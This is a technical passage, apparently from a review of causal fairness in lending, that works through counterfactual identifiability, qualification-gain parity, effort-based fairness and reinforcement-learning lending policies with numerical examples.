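Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, observe that some differences between models don't affect their counterfactual answers. One analyst might measure diligence as a percentile and another in standard deviations, but they will agree about every applicant if both use the same conversion for s+ and s−. Chen and Du call two models exogenously isomorphic if a one-to-one conversion of each background variable, the same in every context, turns one model into the other. They prove that such models give the same answers to all counterfactual questions. They also show that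 data can determine a model up to such conversions if the variables have a known causal order, the background variables are independent, and each variable strictly increases with its own background variable. Javaloy and colleagues had already shown that, given the causal order and independent noise, a normalising flow that perfectly matches the data recovers each noise variable up to an invertible conversion.

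Being able to invert the equations is not enough. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, compare two models of a cause A and an outcome Y:

Y = sgn(A)·U

Y = U

Here sgn(A) is 1 if A is positive and −1 if it is negative, and U is standard normal. Both equations are invertible, and both produce the same distribution of data because a standard normal distribution is symmetric around zero. But for a person with A = 1 and Y = 2, setting A to −1 gives Y = −2 in the first model and Y = 2 in the second.

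Tan and colleagues study robotics, where the same hidden disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot touches it. Instead of requiring that outcomes always increase with U, they make the weaker assumption that the conversion between any two models that fit the data is the same in every context. In simulations where the direction flipped at a threshold, their method had an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a method that assumed a constant direction. The condition would be difficult for the lender to use because it excludes rivals such as the rank-reversing model by assumption, and the lender can't tell from the records whether this assumption is justified.

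A recorded confounder can help settle the direction. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues recount a 2023 result by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, who showed that invertibility is sufficient if the analyst has variables that satisfy the back-door criterion and change the distribution of the background variable strongly enough. The lender's data on region of birth suggests why. Suppose that growing up in a prosperous region raises U and affects the score only through U. If the score rose with U in one group and fell with it in the other, then in one of the groups applicants from prosperous regions would do worse than those from poor regions. In the records they do better in both groups, which rules out the reversed coupling. It doesn't rule out the independent coupling, which gives each person two background variables for one score and so isn't invertible. With such a confounder, the lender should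 also rank applicants against members of their own group from the same region, since U no longer has the same distribution in both groups as a whole.

Counterfactuals are also harder to infer when a qualification has several components. Suppose the lender keeps an income score and a repayment score, which are independent and standard normal in each group. An applicant in s− is two standard deviations above average on income and average on repayment. One model leaves both scores unchanged under do(s+). Another rotates the noise by a quarter turn in s+, which would make the same applicant average on income and two standard deviations above average on repayment. Both models are invertible and fit the data, since rotating independent standard normal noise doesn't change its distribution.

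De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport to rule out such rotations, choosing the map from noise to data that moves the noise as little as possible. This map generalises the idea of an increasing function to several dimensions, and it is unique if the distributions are smooth enough. They tested it on points on ellipses of unknown shape, where a method must infer the other points from one. In the test without confounding, an earlier flow by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607 per cent, and the best transport-based flow reduced this to 0.76 per cent.

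In that test the true answer was known to the researchers, but a lender would have to decide whether credit scores really follow a transport map. Suppose now that the two scores are independent in s− but have a correlation of 0.6 in s+. For the applicant with scores of 2 and 0, the methods give different answers under do(s+):

| Method | Income score | Repayment score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal order, income first | 2.00 | 1.20 |
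| Causal order, repayment first | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Optimal transport from standard normal noise | 1.90 | 0.63 |

Each answer is the only one possible under its own assumptions, and all three models fit the lender's records equally well.

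## Calculating the average qualification gain

The lender cannot determine from its records what score any one applicant would have had in the other group. But G_s is an average over everyone, and much of what the lender does not know about individuals has no effect on that average.

### The formula and its simulation

Lear and Zhang define the average gain as

G_s = Σ g(x, x′) P(X_s = x′, X = x)

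where the sum runs over all pairs of levels. Each term multiplies the value of a move from x to x′ by the share of people who are at x now and would be at x′ if their attribute were s. In the experiments, g is a difference of cubes, so a rise from level 1 to level 2 is worth 2³ − 1³ = 7 and a rise from level 2 to level 3 is worth 3³ − 2³ = 19. Lear and Zhang then divide by the largest gain from a one-level move, here 19, to keep the values small. That division can wait until the end.

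Suppose that people keep their rank when the attribute changes. Under do(s+), 120 of the 1,000 applicants would rise from level 1 to level 2, another 120 would rise from level 2 to level 3, and the rest would stay where they are. So

G_s+ = 0.12 × 7 + 0.12 × 19 = 3.12

Under do(s−), 180 members of s+ would fall from level 2 to level 1 and another 180 from level 3 to level 2, which gives

G_s− = −0.18 × 7 − 0.18 × 19 = −4.68

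Real qualifications may have too many values for a table like this. Lear and Zhang therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the sum over all possibilities with an average over sampled people:

1. Draw a person from the data and note their qualification x.
2. Set the attribute to s and infer the person's X_s by abduction.
3. Record the gain, and average the gains over everyone drawn.

With 1,000 random draws from the lender's population, the estimate of G_s+ would have a standard error of about 0.2.

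The paper describes the third step as averaging the differences X_s − X, which matches the formula only if every level is worth the same. For the lender, this would give a gap of 0.60, whereas the cubic function, after division by 19, gives 0.41. The gains people make once lending begins are on the cubic scale, so the lender has to average g(X, X_s) if it wants to add those gains to this average.

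### What additivity requires

Lear and Zhang allow any gain function that is additive along a trajectory, the sequence of levels a person passes through:

g(x₁, x_n) = g(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + … + g(x_{n−1}, x_n)

A customer who goes from level 1 to 2, then to 3 and back to 2, gains 7 + 19 − 19 = 7, the same as a customer who goes straight from 1 to 2.

The comparison of baselines used the form φ(x′) − φ(x), which follows from this condition. Pick any level r as a reference point. Going from r to x and then to x′ must be worth the same as going from r to x′ directly:

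g(r, x) + g(x, x′) = g(r, x′)

Now write φ(x) for g(r, x) and rearrange:

g(x, x′) = φ(x′) − φ(x)

Mathematicians call the three-term condition Sincov's equation. *Atlas as solution of Sincov's inequality* (2016) gives its general solution for any group operation, including addition. In Lear and Zhang's cubic function, φ(x) is x³ divided by a constant.

Lear and Zhang's derivation requires the step-by-step gains to add up to the overall gain, so the condition must hold on routes that turn back as well as on those that go steadily up or down. If the lender counted losses double, a customer who rose from level 1 to level 2 and fell back would have a total of 7 − 14 = −7 rather than 0, despite ending where they began.

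### An average that needs no abduction

Lear and Zhang do not take the next step, but it follows from their definitions. Putting φ(x′) − φ(x) into the formula for the average gain gives

G_s = E[φ(X_s)] − E[φ(X)]

The average difference between a person's two levels equals the difference between the average levels, however the two levels are related. We can calculate the first average from P(x | do(s)) alone and the second from the records alone, so we don't need a structural model of individuals. The same is true if each group has its own additive gain function.

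With φ(x) = x³ and no confounding, the first term is the group's recorded average, 16.1 for s+ and 8.3 for s−. The second comes from the pooled row of the lender's first table:

E[φ(X)] = 0.32 × 1 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.38 × 27 = 12.98

Subtracting this from the two group averages gives 3.12 and −4.68 again. Their difference is 7.8, and dividing by 19 gives 0.41, so the unequal start is equivalent to about two fifths of a step from level 2 to level 3. If region of birth is a confounder, the adjusted gap of 4.8 reduces this to 0.25.

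The lender still has to make an assumption about confounding, but it doesn't need to assume anything about how a person's two scores are related. A randomised experiment, if feasible, would be enough to estimate G_s.

For calculating the average gain, the neural networks that Lear and Zhang use for abduction are a roundabout way of estimating two averages, though they may still help when a qualification has many components. The direct calculation can also be used to check the networks. If the simulated G_s differs from the directly calculated value by more than sampling error, the network has not learned the groups' distributions. Agreement between the two would not show that the network's individual counterfactuals are right.

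### Where the coupling matters

Who gains depends heavily on the assumed relation between a person's levels in the two groups, and the average does not show this. The table gives the average gain for members of s− under do(s+), first if people keep their rank, then if their level in one group carries no information about their level in the other, and finally if ranks reverse.

| Observed level in s− | Share of s− | Rank preserved | Independent | Rank reversed |
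|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 15.1 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −10.9 | −26.0 |
| Average gain | | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Average, counting only improvements | | 7.8 | 10.4 | 13.0 |

If ranks are preserved, 60 per cent of people at level 1 would gain 7, so the average gain at that level is 4.2. Under the independent coupling, everyone's expected qualification is the s+ average of 16.1, so on average a person now at level 1 would gain 15.1 and a person now at level 3 would lose 10.9.

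A lender that wanted to help the people the attribute had held back most would start with level 2 in the first case and level 1 in the second.

The last row replaces every loss with zero, as an analyst might do to measure the attribute's harm without offsetting it against any benefits. Under the independent coupling, those at level 2 gain 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 and those at level 3 gain nothing, so the average is 0.5 × 15.1 + 0.3 × 9.5 = 10.4. This gain function is not additive, because going from level 1 to 3 and back to 2 would count as 26, while going straight from 1 to 2 would count as 7.

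The number of people harmed also depends on the coupling. The share of s− who would have been at a higher level in s+ is 60 per cent with ranks preserved, 55 per cent under the independent coupling and 50 per cent with ranks reversed. A court deciding who should receive compensation would need this kind of figure, which cannot be calculated from G_s.

### The choice of scale

Additivity does not determine φ. Lear and Zhang argue that moving from advanced to expert takes more effort than moving from beginner to intermediate, so gains at high levels should count for more. Many functions would weight gains this way, and Lear and Zhang give no reason for choosing cubes in particular.

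In the lender's table, 30 per cent of each group is at level 2, so the value of level 2 cancels and the difference between G_s+ and G_s− is 0.3 × (φ(3) − φ(1)). The result after division by the largest step still depends on the scale:

| Scale | φ at the three levels | Difference | Divided by the largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27 | 7.8 | 0.41 |
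| Cubes, with levels numbered from 0 | 0, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 0.34 |
| Only level 3 counts | 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Numbering the levels from 0 lowers the estimate from 0.41 to 0.34, even though the applicants are unchanged. The last row shows the gap in approval rates when the lender approves only applicants at level 3.

The choice of scale can change which group has the higher average. Suppose everyone in one group is at level 2, while the other group is split evenly between levels 1 and 3. If the steps between levels are equal, the groups have the same average. If the levels are cubed, the split group averages 14 and the other group averages 8. If the step from 1 to 2 is worth more than the step from 2 to 3, the group at level 2 has the higher average.

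The lender does not have this problem. In s+, 80 per cent of applicants are at level 2 or above and 50 per cent are at level 3, while in s− the figures are 50 and 20 per cent. Since s+ has the larger share above every cut-off, any φ that rises with the level puts it ahead. An analyst whose data have this pattern can say which group is ahead without defending a particular scale, but the size of the lead still depends on the scale.

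### Measuring effort directly

Lear and Zhang justify the cubic scale by effort but do not measure effort. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) calculate effort from the lender's decision rule. They define a rejected applicant's effort as the smallest weighted change that would get the applicant approved. The weights represent how hard each feature is to change, and features that nobody can change get prohibitively large weights.

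For a rule that adds up points, as logistic regression does on its log-odds scale, the cost has a simple formula if no limit on the changes gets in the way:

effort = shortfall / √(Σ w_j² / c_j)

Here w_j is the number of points that one unit of feature j adds, and c_j is its cost weight. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short, a unit of income adds 3 points, a unit of savings adds 4, and both cost weights are 1. The applicant can close the gap with the least effort by raising income by 1.2 units and savings by 1.6, which takes an effort of 10 / √(9 + 16) = 2.

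If each extra unit of income also led the applicant to save half a unit more, a unit of income would add 5 points in total and the effort would fall to about 1.56. Fang and colleagues call this figure causal effort, because it counts only the changes applicants make directly. Causal effort can also be higher than the first figure, if the side effects of a change count against the applicant.

Effort in this sense covers only the people the lender rejects, and it does not involve setting anyone's attribute. Suppose the lender approves only level 3 and measures the effort of climbing on the cubic scale. The average effort among rejected applicants is 21.8 in s+ and 23.4 in s−. The gap is only 1.6 because these averages do not reflect the rejection rates, which are 50 per cent in s+ and 80 per cent in s−. If approved applicants count as needing no effort, the averages are 10.9 and 18.7, and the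 gap is 7.8 again.

Fang and colleagues tested the measure on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018 whose borrowers had reported being male or female. The women had lower average incomes than the men, about $88,000 against $131,000, but almost the same credit scores, and about 7 per cent of each group defaulted. The researchers trained models that came close to satisfying one of three standard group fairness criteria, such as equal approval rates. Even so, the women these models rejected were further from approval than the rejected men.

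Adding a penalty for the effort gap during training cut the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A penalty on causal effort cut it by more than 90 per cent, but the model predicted defaults less accurately and the lender's expected losses rose.

Lenders had granted every loan in the data, so the "rejected" applicants are borrowers whom the model would have turned down. The original disparity also varied widely between the five training runs. Fang and colleagues measured it partly by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of effort. This distance averaged 0.126, with a standard deviation of 0.095. The smallest causal penalty reduced the gap in average effort by more than 90 per cent but lowered the distance only to 0.108, so the distributions still differed even when the averages were nearly equal.

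Fang and colleagues use an effort gap to ask whether a lender could reduce the burden without weakening its legitimate standards. They do not treat the gap as proof of unfairness, since one group's rejected applicants may be further from approval for reasons relevant to repayment.

The cost weights matter here as much as φ does in G_s. For one rejected applicant with an income of 92,000 dollars, the method produced several plans, all of which added a co-borrower. One plan also required 14 more points of credit score and 7,000 dollars more income, while another required 6 more points and 99,000 dollars more income. With some smaller changes included, the efforts under the chosen weights were 0.159 and 0.160. Few applicants would find doubling their income about as easy as gaining another 8 points of credit score.

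### Whether counterfactual fairness is a group criterion too

The average gain is a comparison of group averages, even though its definition refers to individual counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues called counterfactual fairness a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that the two are equivalent would similarly reduce counterfactual fairness to a group criterion.

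The step from counterfactual fairness to parity requires the background variables to be independent of the attribute. A lender might, for example, approve everyone born in a prosperous region and nobody else. Changing an applicant's attribute would not change where the applicant was born, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But two thirds of s+ and only a quarter of s− come from prosperous regions, so approval rates would be 67 and 25 per cent. Silva makes the general point that parity need not follow when a predictor uses variables that come before the attribute.

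In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that, for a given causal model, a predictor with parity may not be counterfactually fair. They answer that they start with only the predictor and can build a causal model of their choice. The theorem then holds but loses most of its interest, because the lender wants to know about the model that produced its applicants' scores. Silva imagines an adversary who uses the same freedom to pick, for any predictor with parity, a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor unfair.

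The unfairness to individuals can be large. In Silva's example of scores standardised within each group, suppose that the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds is 0.5. An applicant who scores two standard deviations above one group's average would then score, on average, only one above the other group's average, and individual scores would vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the correlation were 1, the applicant's position would not change.

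Silva accepts that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness if the causal assumptions are strong enough. Suppose X = A + ε, where the attribute A is continuous and each person's ε is the same whatever the value of A. A linear predictor that is independent of A must then be based on X − A, which equals ε, so it is counterfactually fair. If a person could have a different ε for each value of A, the same predictor might be unfair, and no experiment could detect the change.

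### What the law school comparison showed

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared prediction methods on the law school data. Two simple methods find each student's position within their own group and assign the grade at the same position in the whole population. One assumes normal distributions and the other uses ranks. Their typical errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the latent-knowledge predictor and 0.908 for the residual-based predictor.

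The simple methods also preserved the ranking of students within each group, while the causal predictors changed it. Rosenblatt and Witter propose preserving this ranking as a separate fairness goal. They reason that if one person does better than another under the same unfair conditions, that person should also do better without those conditions.

This fairness principle is close to the rank-preserving coupling. If the coupling is right and nothing confounds the attribute, the rank method is counterfactually fair.

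The residual predictor failed a test of parity, which checks whether the groups' predictions have the same distribution (p < 10⁻¹⁴). Rosenblatt and Witter say the predictor "ostensibly satisfies" counterfactual fairness but doesn't meet the condition that its background variables be independent of the attribute. Silva objects that such statements are meaningless if the causal model is wrong. His reading seems better, because the failed test is evidence against the linear model.

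### Causal graphs and group criteria

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask which group criterion, if any, matches counterfactual fairness under a given causal graph. They find a different match for each of three common problems with data:

| Problem with the data | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects the recorded outcome but not the true one | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
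| The attribute and the outcome affect who is in the data | Social status and illness affect who has laboratory tests | Equalised odds: equal decision rates among people with the same outcome |
| The attribute and the predictors affect who is in the data | Group and finances affect who banks with a lender | Calibration: equal outcome rates among people with the same decision |

They checked this by adding a simulated attribute to the Adult income data and creating each problem in turn. With the recording error, a counterfactually fair predictor gave positive decisions at nearly the same rate in both groups, with a difference of 0.0005. Under the two kinds of selection, the rates differed by 0.13 and 0.14, although the predictor came within 0.002 of equalised odds in the first case and within 0.004 of calibration in the second. An auditor who tested only for demographic parity would have failed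 the predictor in both cases. This matters to the lender because its records cover only people who applied.

The matches rest on several assumptions, including that nothing confounds the attribute and that the link between attribute and outcome is what Anthis and Veitch call purely spurious. This means that once the analyst knows a person's attribute, only features that the attribute does not affect carry any further information about the outcome. The second assumption would be false if worse schooling lowered both the credit scores of people in s− and their ability to repay.

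They also assume faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel exactly. This assumption explains much of the apparent conflict with Silva. When a score is standardised within each group, the attribute's effect on the score cancels with its role in the formula, and Silva himself compares a similar construction to an unfaithful distribution.

Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for group criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness. But a tool that adjusts a predictor until parity holds may reach parity through a cancellation of this kind, so the lender would have least reason to trust the match when it had trained the predictor for parity.

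Zhang and colleagues add that equal opportunity, a version of equalised odds that considers only qualified people, protects individuals within a group no better than parity does.

### Parity among people of equal ability

The narrower equivalence in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, with parity among people who share the same hidden ability V, depends on an unusual way of computing counterfactuals. The model assumes that V is independent of the attribute and the analyst can recover V exactly from a person's features and attribute. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst keeps V, changes the attribute and redraws all other influences, such as whether a noisy neighbour disturbs a student's homework.

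Redrawing luck can change whether a rule satisfies the criterion. The rule discussed earlier approves level 3 in s+ and levels 2 and 3 in s−. In the extreme case where everyone has the same ability and the rest is luck, this rule is unfair under the original definition, because an applicant at level 1 in s− is refused but would have an even chance of approval in s+. If luck is redrawn, the applicant would have an even chance in s− as well, so the rule satisfies the criterion. Conditional parity is then the same as ordinary parity. The two differ only to the extent that the lender attributes differences in scores to differences in ability.

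In a simulated population where a feature rose with ability in one group and fell with it in the other, enforcing ordinary parity left a quarter of the original conditional unfairness. Enforcing parity at each level of ability removed all of it, but with a larger prediction error.

On the law school data, the effect of the ordinary parity method on conditional unfairness depended on how the researchers estimated ability. The method reduced conditional unfairness to 9 per cent of its original level when they used the latent-knowledge model of Kusner and colleagues, but increased it to 16.6 times its original level when they used a neural network.

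## Training a decision policy to equalise qualification gains

The attribute gives s+ a starting lead of 7.8 over s− on the cubic scale, or 4.8 if region of birth is a confounder. The lender's decisions can change that lead, since a repaid loan raises a customer's score and a default lowers it. Lear and Zhang train a lending policy so that customers' later gains offset the unequal start.

### Why equal approvals may not close the gap

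The lender might hope that approving both groups at the same rate would bring their scores together. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that this can backfire after a single round of loans. In their model, a loan changes the score of someone at level x by Δ(x) on average, and a refusal leaves it where it was. If π(x) is the chance of approval at level x, the average score in group s changes by

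Σ P(x | s) π(x) Δ(x)

Suppose that 90 per cent of borrowers at level 3 repay, 80 per cent at level 2 and 50 per cent at level 1. Repaying adds 10 points to a credit score, and defaulting takes away 60. A loan raises the score by 3 points on average at level 3 but lowers it by 4 at level 2. If the lender approves only borrowers at level 3, the average score in s− rises by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. To match the approval rate in s+, the lender would also have to approve borrowers in s− at level 2, and the average score in s− would fall by 0.6 points instead.

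With a milder penalty for default, the same rule would help s−. Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. So can equal opportunity, which here means equal approval rates among people who would repay. A lender that only maximises profit does not lower the group's average if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. As an alternative to both rules, Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's improvement directly, with a limit on how much profit the lender gives up.

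Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, followed the process over many rounds, until the share of qualified people in each group settled. In one case, equally qualified people look the same to the lender whatever their group, but the groups respond differently to decisions. If acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified next time, perhaps because a loan pays for training, both rules narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged. If acceptance makes them less likely to be qualified, perhaps because they put in less effort, both rules widen the gap or leave it unchanged. They also found cases where two groups would have ended up equally qualified without any rule, but imposing one created a gap.

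Repeated decisions also make equal opportunity hard to interpret. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations in which a lender satisfied equal opportunity at every step but not over the whole period. Suppose the lender approves half of the creditworthy applicants in each group in the first year and 90 per cent in the second. If s+ has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, its overall approval rate is 80 per cent. If s− has 300 and then 100, its rate is 60 per cent.

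### Lending as a Markov decision process

Lear and Zhang require equal qualification gains instead of equal decisions. They model repeated lending as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and decision. The state consists of a customer's qualification x and group s. In each round, the policy π(d | x, s) gives the probability of approving (d = 1) or refusing (d = 0) the customer. The customer then moves to qualification x′ with probability P(x′ | x, d, s), and the lender receives a reward, such as interest or the loss from a default.

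Deploying a policy is also an intervention, written do(π), because it replaces whatever rule the lender used before. Setting the attribute to s as well gives the value function, the total gain that a customer starting at level x can expect over T rounds:

V_π(x, s) = E[g(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + … + g(x_T, x_{T+1}) | x₁ = x]

Bellman's equation splits this total into the gain in the next round and the gain from then on:

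V_π(x, s) = Σ_d π(d | x, s) Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, d, s) (g(x, x′) + V_π(x′, s))

For the three-level example, suppose that a repaid loan moves a customer up one level and a default moves them down one, but nobody can go above level 3 or below level 1. With the same repayment rates as before, one loan is worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 at level 1, 0.8 × 19 − 0.2 × 7 = 13.8 at level 2 and −0.1 × 19 = −1.9 at level 3, where a customer can only fall. If the lender approves everyone and two rounds remain, a customer at level 1 can expect

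0.5 × (7 + 13.8) + 0.5 × (0 + 3.5) = 12.15

Most of this comes from the chance of taking the second loan at level 2.

### Qualification gain parity

A policy satisfies qualification gain parity if C_π is zero, where

C_π = E[V_π(X₁, s+)] − E[V_π(X₁, s−)]

To include the unequal start, equation 6 in the paper adds the gains from the fictitious period before the first loan:

C_π = (G_s+ − G_s−) + E[V_π(X₁, s+)] − E[V_π(X₁, s−)]

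For the lender, the first bracket is 7.8, so parity requires later gains under the policy to be 7.8 higher for s− than for s+. The table shows how much of that difference one round of lending could produce, assuming no confounding.

| Whom the lender approves | Gain in s+ | Gain in s− | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.80 |
| Levels 2 and 3 in both groups | 3.19 | 3.76 | 7.23 |
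| Everyone | 3.89 | 5.51 | 6.18 |
| Levels 1 and 2 in s−, nobody in s+ | 0.00 | 5.89 | 1.91 |
| Levels 1 and 2 in s−, only level 3 in s+ | −0.95 | 5.89 | 0.96 |

No policy can close the gap in one round with these repayment rates. The last policy comes closest, but partly by lending in s+ only to customers whose level cannot rise. Under parity, a loss in s+ is as good a way to close the gap as an equal gain in s−, so the levelling-down objection applies. Only the lender's profit motive or an extra rule can steer the policy towards raising s−.

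Because the gain function is additive, the shared baseline and all the levels in between cancel, which leaves

C_π = E[φ(X_{T+1}) under do(s+)] − E[φ(X_{T+1}) under do(s−)]

Parity therefore equalises the average of φ at the end. This only works if the sum gives every round the same weight. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount later rounds, and the changes in each round would then no longer add up to the total change.

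Lear and Zhang describe equation 6 as a way to pursue equal qualification distributions, but equal averages do not guarantee equal distributions. Suppose s+ keeps its present distribution, with an average φ of 16.1, while s− ends with 58 per cent at level 3 and 42 per cent at level 1. The average in s− is then also about 16.1 and parity holds, although the share of members at the lowest level is twice as large in s− as in s+.

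If region of birth is a confounder, parity requires s− to gain only 4.8 more than s+. If a lender achieved this difference between the recorded groups, their averages would still be 3.0 apart at the end, because more members of s+ come from prosperous regions. To apply the definition consistently, the lender would also have to calculate the later gains from the adjusted starting distributions.

### Direct, indirect and spurious policy effects

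If a policy fails the test, the lender may want to know whether its loans or outside conditions caused the failure. Lear and Zhang split C_π into three parts using two hypothetical policies.

The first refuses everyone, so any gains under it come from the environment. The second is a mixture: customers move between levels as they do under the real policy, but each round's gain counts as if the lender had refused them in that round. Write V_π(s), V_mix(s) and V_0(s) for the average total gains under the real policy, the mixture and universal refusal. The parts are

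Direct = [V_π(s+) − V_mix(s+)] − [V_π(s−) − V_mix(s−)]

Indirect = [V_mix(s+) − V_0(s+)] − [V_mix(s−) − V_0(s−)]

Spurious = V_0(s+) − V_0(s−)

The first two formulas in the printed paper mistakenly have s+ instead of s− in the mixture term of the second bracket. These errors cancel in the sum, so the total is still correct.

One customer from s− starts at level 1 and one from s+ starts at level 2. In the first of two rounds, each gets a loan, is certain to repay it and moves up one level. In the second round, the lender refuses both. A refused customer below level 3 has a 10 per cent chance of rising one level anyway.

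| | s−, from level 1 | s+, from level 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain under the real policy | 8.90 | 19.00 | 10.10 |
| Gain under the mixture | 2.60 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Gain if always refused | 1.52 | 3.61 | 2.09 |
| Direct part | 6.30 | 17.10 | 10.80 |
| Indirect part | 1.08 | −1.71 | −2.79 |
| Spurious part | 1.52 | 3.61 | 2.09 |

For the customer in s−, the loan is worth 7, and the chance of rising from level 2 afterwards is worth 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. The mixture replaces the 7 with 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, the expected gain if the lender had refused the loan. The indirect part is positive for this customer because the loan led to a level where an unaided rise is worth more, and negative for the customer in s+, who is at the top level and cannot rise further. With the formulas as printed, the direct effect would be 10.10, equal to the whole disparity, and the indirect effect would be −2.09.

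The names "direct" and "indirect" can mislead, because the indirect part covers only the way past loans change what would happen to people without a loan. If refused customers never changed level, the last two policies would produce no gains, and the entire disparity would count as direct, including the benefit of a second loan that a customer got only because the first had raised their score.

"Spurious" referred to confounding when the lender divided its recorded gap, but here it covers everything that would happen if the lender refused every application. If employers discriminated against s− and this kept lowering the group's scores, the effect would be spurious even though the attribute caused it. The 7.8 from the unequal start would also be spurious, since no lending policy can change it.

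### Benefit fairness

Parity concerns totals for whole groups. Lear and Zhang also constrain individual decisions, using a criterion called benefit fairness from Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023). The benefit of a treatment is how much it improves the expected outcome for people with given observed characteristics. A policy is benefit-fair if people with equal benefit have the same chance of treatment whichever group they belong to.

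Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate benefit fairness with an example about cancer surgery. Severity of illness runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by a third of their severity score, regardless of sex. The doctors operate on everyone whose severity exceeds one half. This rule is benefit-fair, but it treats 75 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women because more of the men are severely ill.

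The criterion uses only what doctors can estimate, because they cannot tell which patients surgery would save. A doctor who could tell might object that the rule treats seven eighths of the men in that group but only half of the women. When operations are limited, treating the patients with the highest benefit and drawing lots among those tied at the cut-off saves the most lives and is also benefit-fair. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a stricter criterion for cases where discrimination has affected the benefit itself.

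For the lender, the benefit is the expected gain with a loan minus the expected gain without one:

Δ(x, s) = Σ_x′ (P(x′ | x, d = 1, s) − P(x′ | x, d = 0, s)) g(x, x′)

Lear and Zhang show that the direct effect equals the difference between the groups in π(1 | x, s) Δ(x, s), the chance of a loan times its benefit, accumulated over the levels that customers pass through. A benefit-fair policy has no direct effect on the disparity if both groups pass through levels with the same benefits equally often, but otherwise it generally does. In the one-round example, approving levels 2 and 3 in both groups is benefit-fair, but it gives s− 0.57 more benefit than s+ because fewer members of s− are at level 3.

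When the unequal start is included, this lender reaches parity only if later gains favour s− by 7.8, which a direct effect of zero would not achieve. If scores do not change without loans, all of the 7.8 must come from the direct effect. The two policies that nearly closed the gap in one round both broke benefit fairness by treating customers at the same level differently according to group.

The conflict fades with time if the groups differ only in where they start. Suppose the lender approves everyone in every round, and repayment rates at each level stay the same for both groups. The gap falls from 7.8 to 6.2 after one round, 3.5 after two and 0.8 after five, because customers' starting points matter less each round. A benefit-fair policy can therefore come close to parity over a long enough period. This would fail if members of s− were less likely to repay at the same level, or if outside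 conditions kept lowering their scores.

### The training objective

Lear and Zhang use reinforcement learning, in which software improves a policy by trial and error. Their policy is a neural network that takes a customer's score and group and returns a probability of approval. It can therefore use the attribute, unlike a policy that has to ignore it. The network learns by maximising

J = profit − β_KL × change − β_C × C² − β_Λ × Λ

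The first two terms come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method. The profit term makes a decision more likely if it earned more than the policy's average at that level. The change term penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one, so that one batch of lucky loans doesn't change it too much. The βs weight the penalties.

The third term penalises the gain disparity. Its gradient, the direction in which training pushes the policy, is

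∇C² = 2C × ∇C

G_s+ − G_s− is a constant, so its own gradient is zero, but it still changes C. If both groups gained 2 from lending, C would be zero without the constant and training would not change the policy. With the constant, C is 7.8 and training pushes the policy towards larger gains in s− or smaller gains in s+.

During training, the software estimates C by averaging the gain still to come over all the decisions in a batch, including those late in a customer's history. The estimate therefore depends on when a group makes its gains as well as how large they are. Suppose that s− gains 10 in the first of two rounds and nothing in the second, while s+ gains nothing in the first and 10 in the second. Both groups gain 10 in total, but the average gain still to come is 5 in s− and 10 in s+, so the penalty would not be zero.

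The last term, Λ, compares every possible pair of one customer from each group:

Λ = Σ_x,x′ w × |π(1 | x, s+) − π(1 | x′, s−)| × P(x | s+) P(x′ | s−)

w = ε / (ε + |Δ(x, s+) − Δ(x′, s−)|)

The weight w is 1 for two customers with the same benefit and one half if their benefits differ by ε, a small number chosen in advance. Λ adapts the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. Because the weight never reaches zero, Λ also penalises some differences that benefit fairness allows. For example, approving customers at level 2 and refusing those at level 1 in both groups is benefit-fair, but Λ is zero only if everyone has the same chance of a loan. A small ε keeps this effect weak.

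Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, object to putting fairness penalties into the objective because someone has to choose the weights, and others can question the trade-off they imply. A badly chosen weight may also lead to a policy that avoids the penalty in unintended ways, for instance by making only overcautious decisions. Their method instead adjusts the advantage, the amount by which a decision beats the policy's average. It lowers the advantage whenever unfairness exceeds a set tolerance, and lowers it further if unfairness is still growing. This removes the penalty from the objective, but the analyst must still choose the tolerance and the size of each reduction.

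### The lending experiments

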